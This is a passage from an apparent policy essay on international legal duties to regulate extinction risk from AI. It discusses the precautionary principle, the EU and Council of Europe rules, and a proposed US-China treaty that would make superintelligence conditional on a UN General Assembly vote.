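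Only a treaty could directly bind several countries. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that governments already have a legal duty to act. They consider the precautionary principle a general principle of international law. Under this principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay preventing possible harm that is serious and irreversible. They conclude that this principle, together with states' duty to protect life under human rights law, obliges every state to regulate the risk of extinction from AI.

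If they are right, negotiators would not have to start from nothing. But they acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the content of the precautionary principle, so a state that wants to race ahead can choose the weaker reading. The duty they describe is to regulate, so a government could fulfil it by decree, without consulting the public.

Druzin and colleagues complain that neither the EU's AI Act nor the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI deals directly with extinction. The European code of practice has since narrowed this gap by listing loss of human control among the risks that companies must assess. The larger gap is in the United States and China, which are home to nearly all the leading developers. An agreement between those two governments could quickly bind almost every frontier developer, but they would be acting for little more than a fifth of the world's people.

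Other governments could have a say without any one of them gaining a veto. The United States and China could agree not to allow superintelligence until two-thirds of the UN General Assembly had approved the evidence of its safety. The Assembly already requires a two-thirds majority for important decisions. Its resolutions do not normally bind states, so the two governments would have to write this condition into their own treaty and laws. The vote would also represent people very unevenly, because Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Some of the governments voting would also never have faced a free election.
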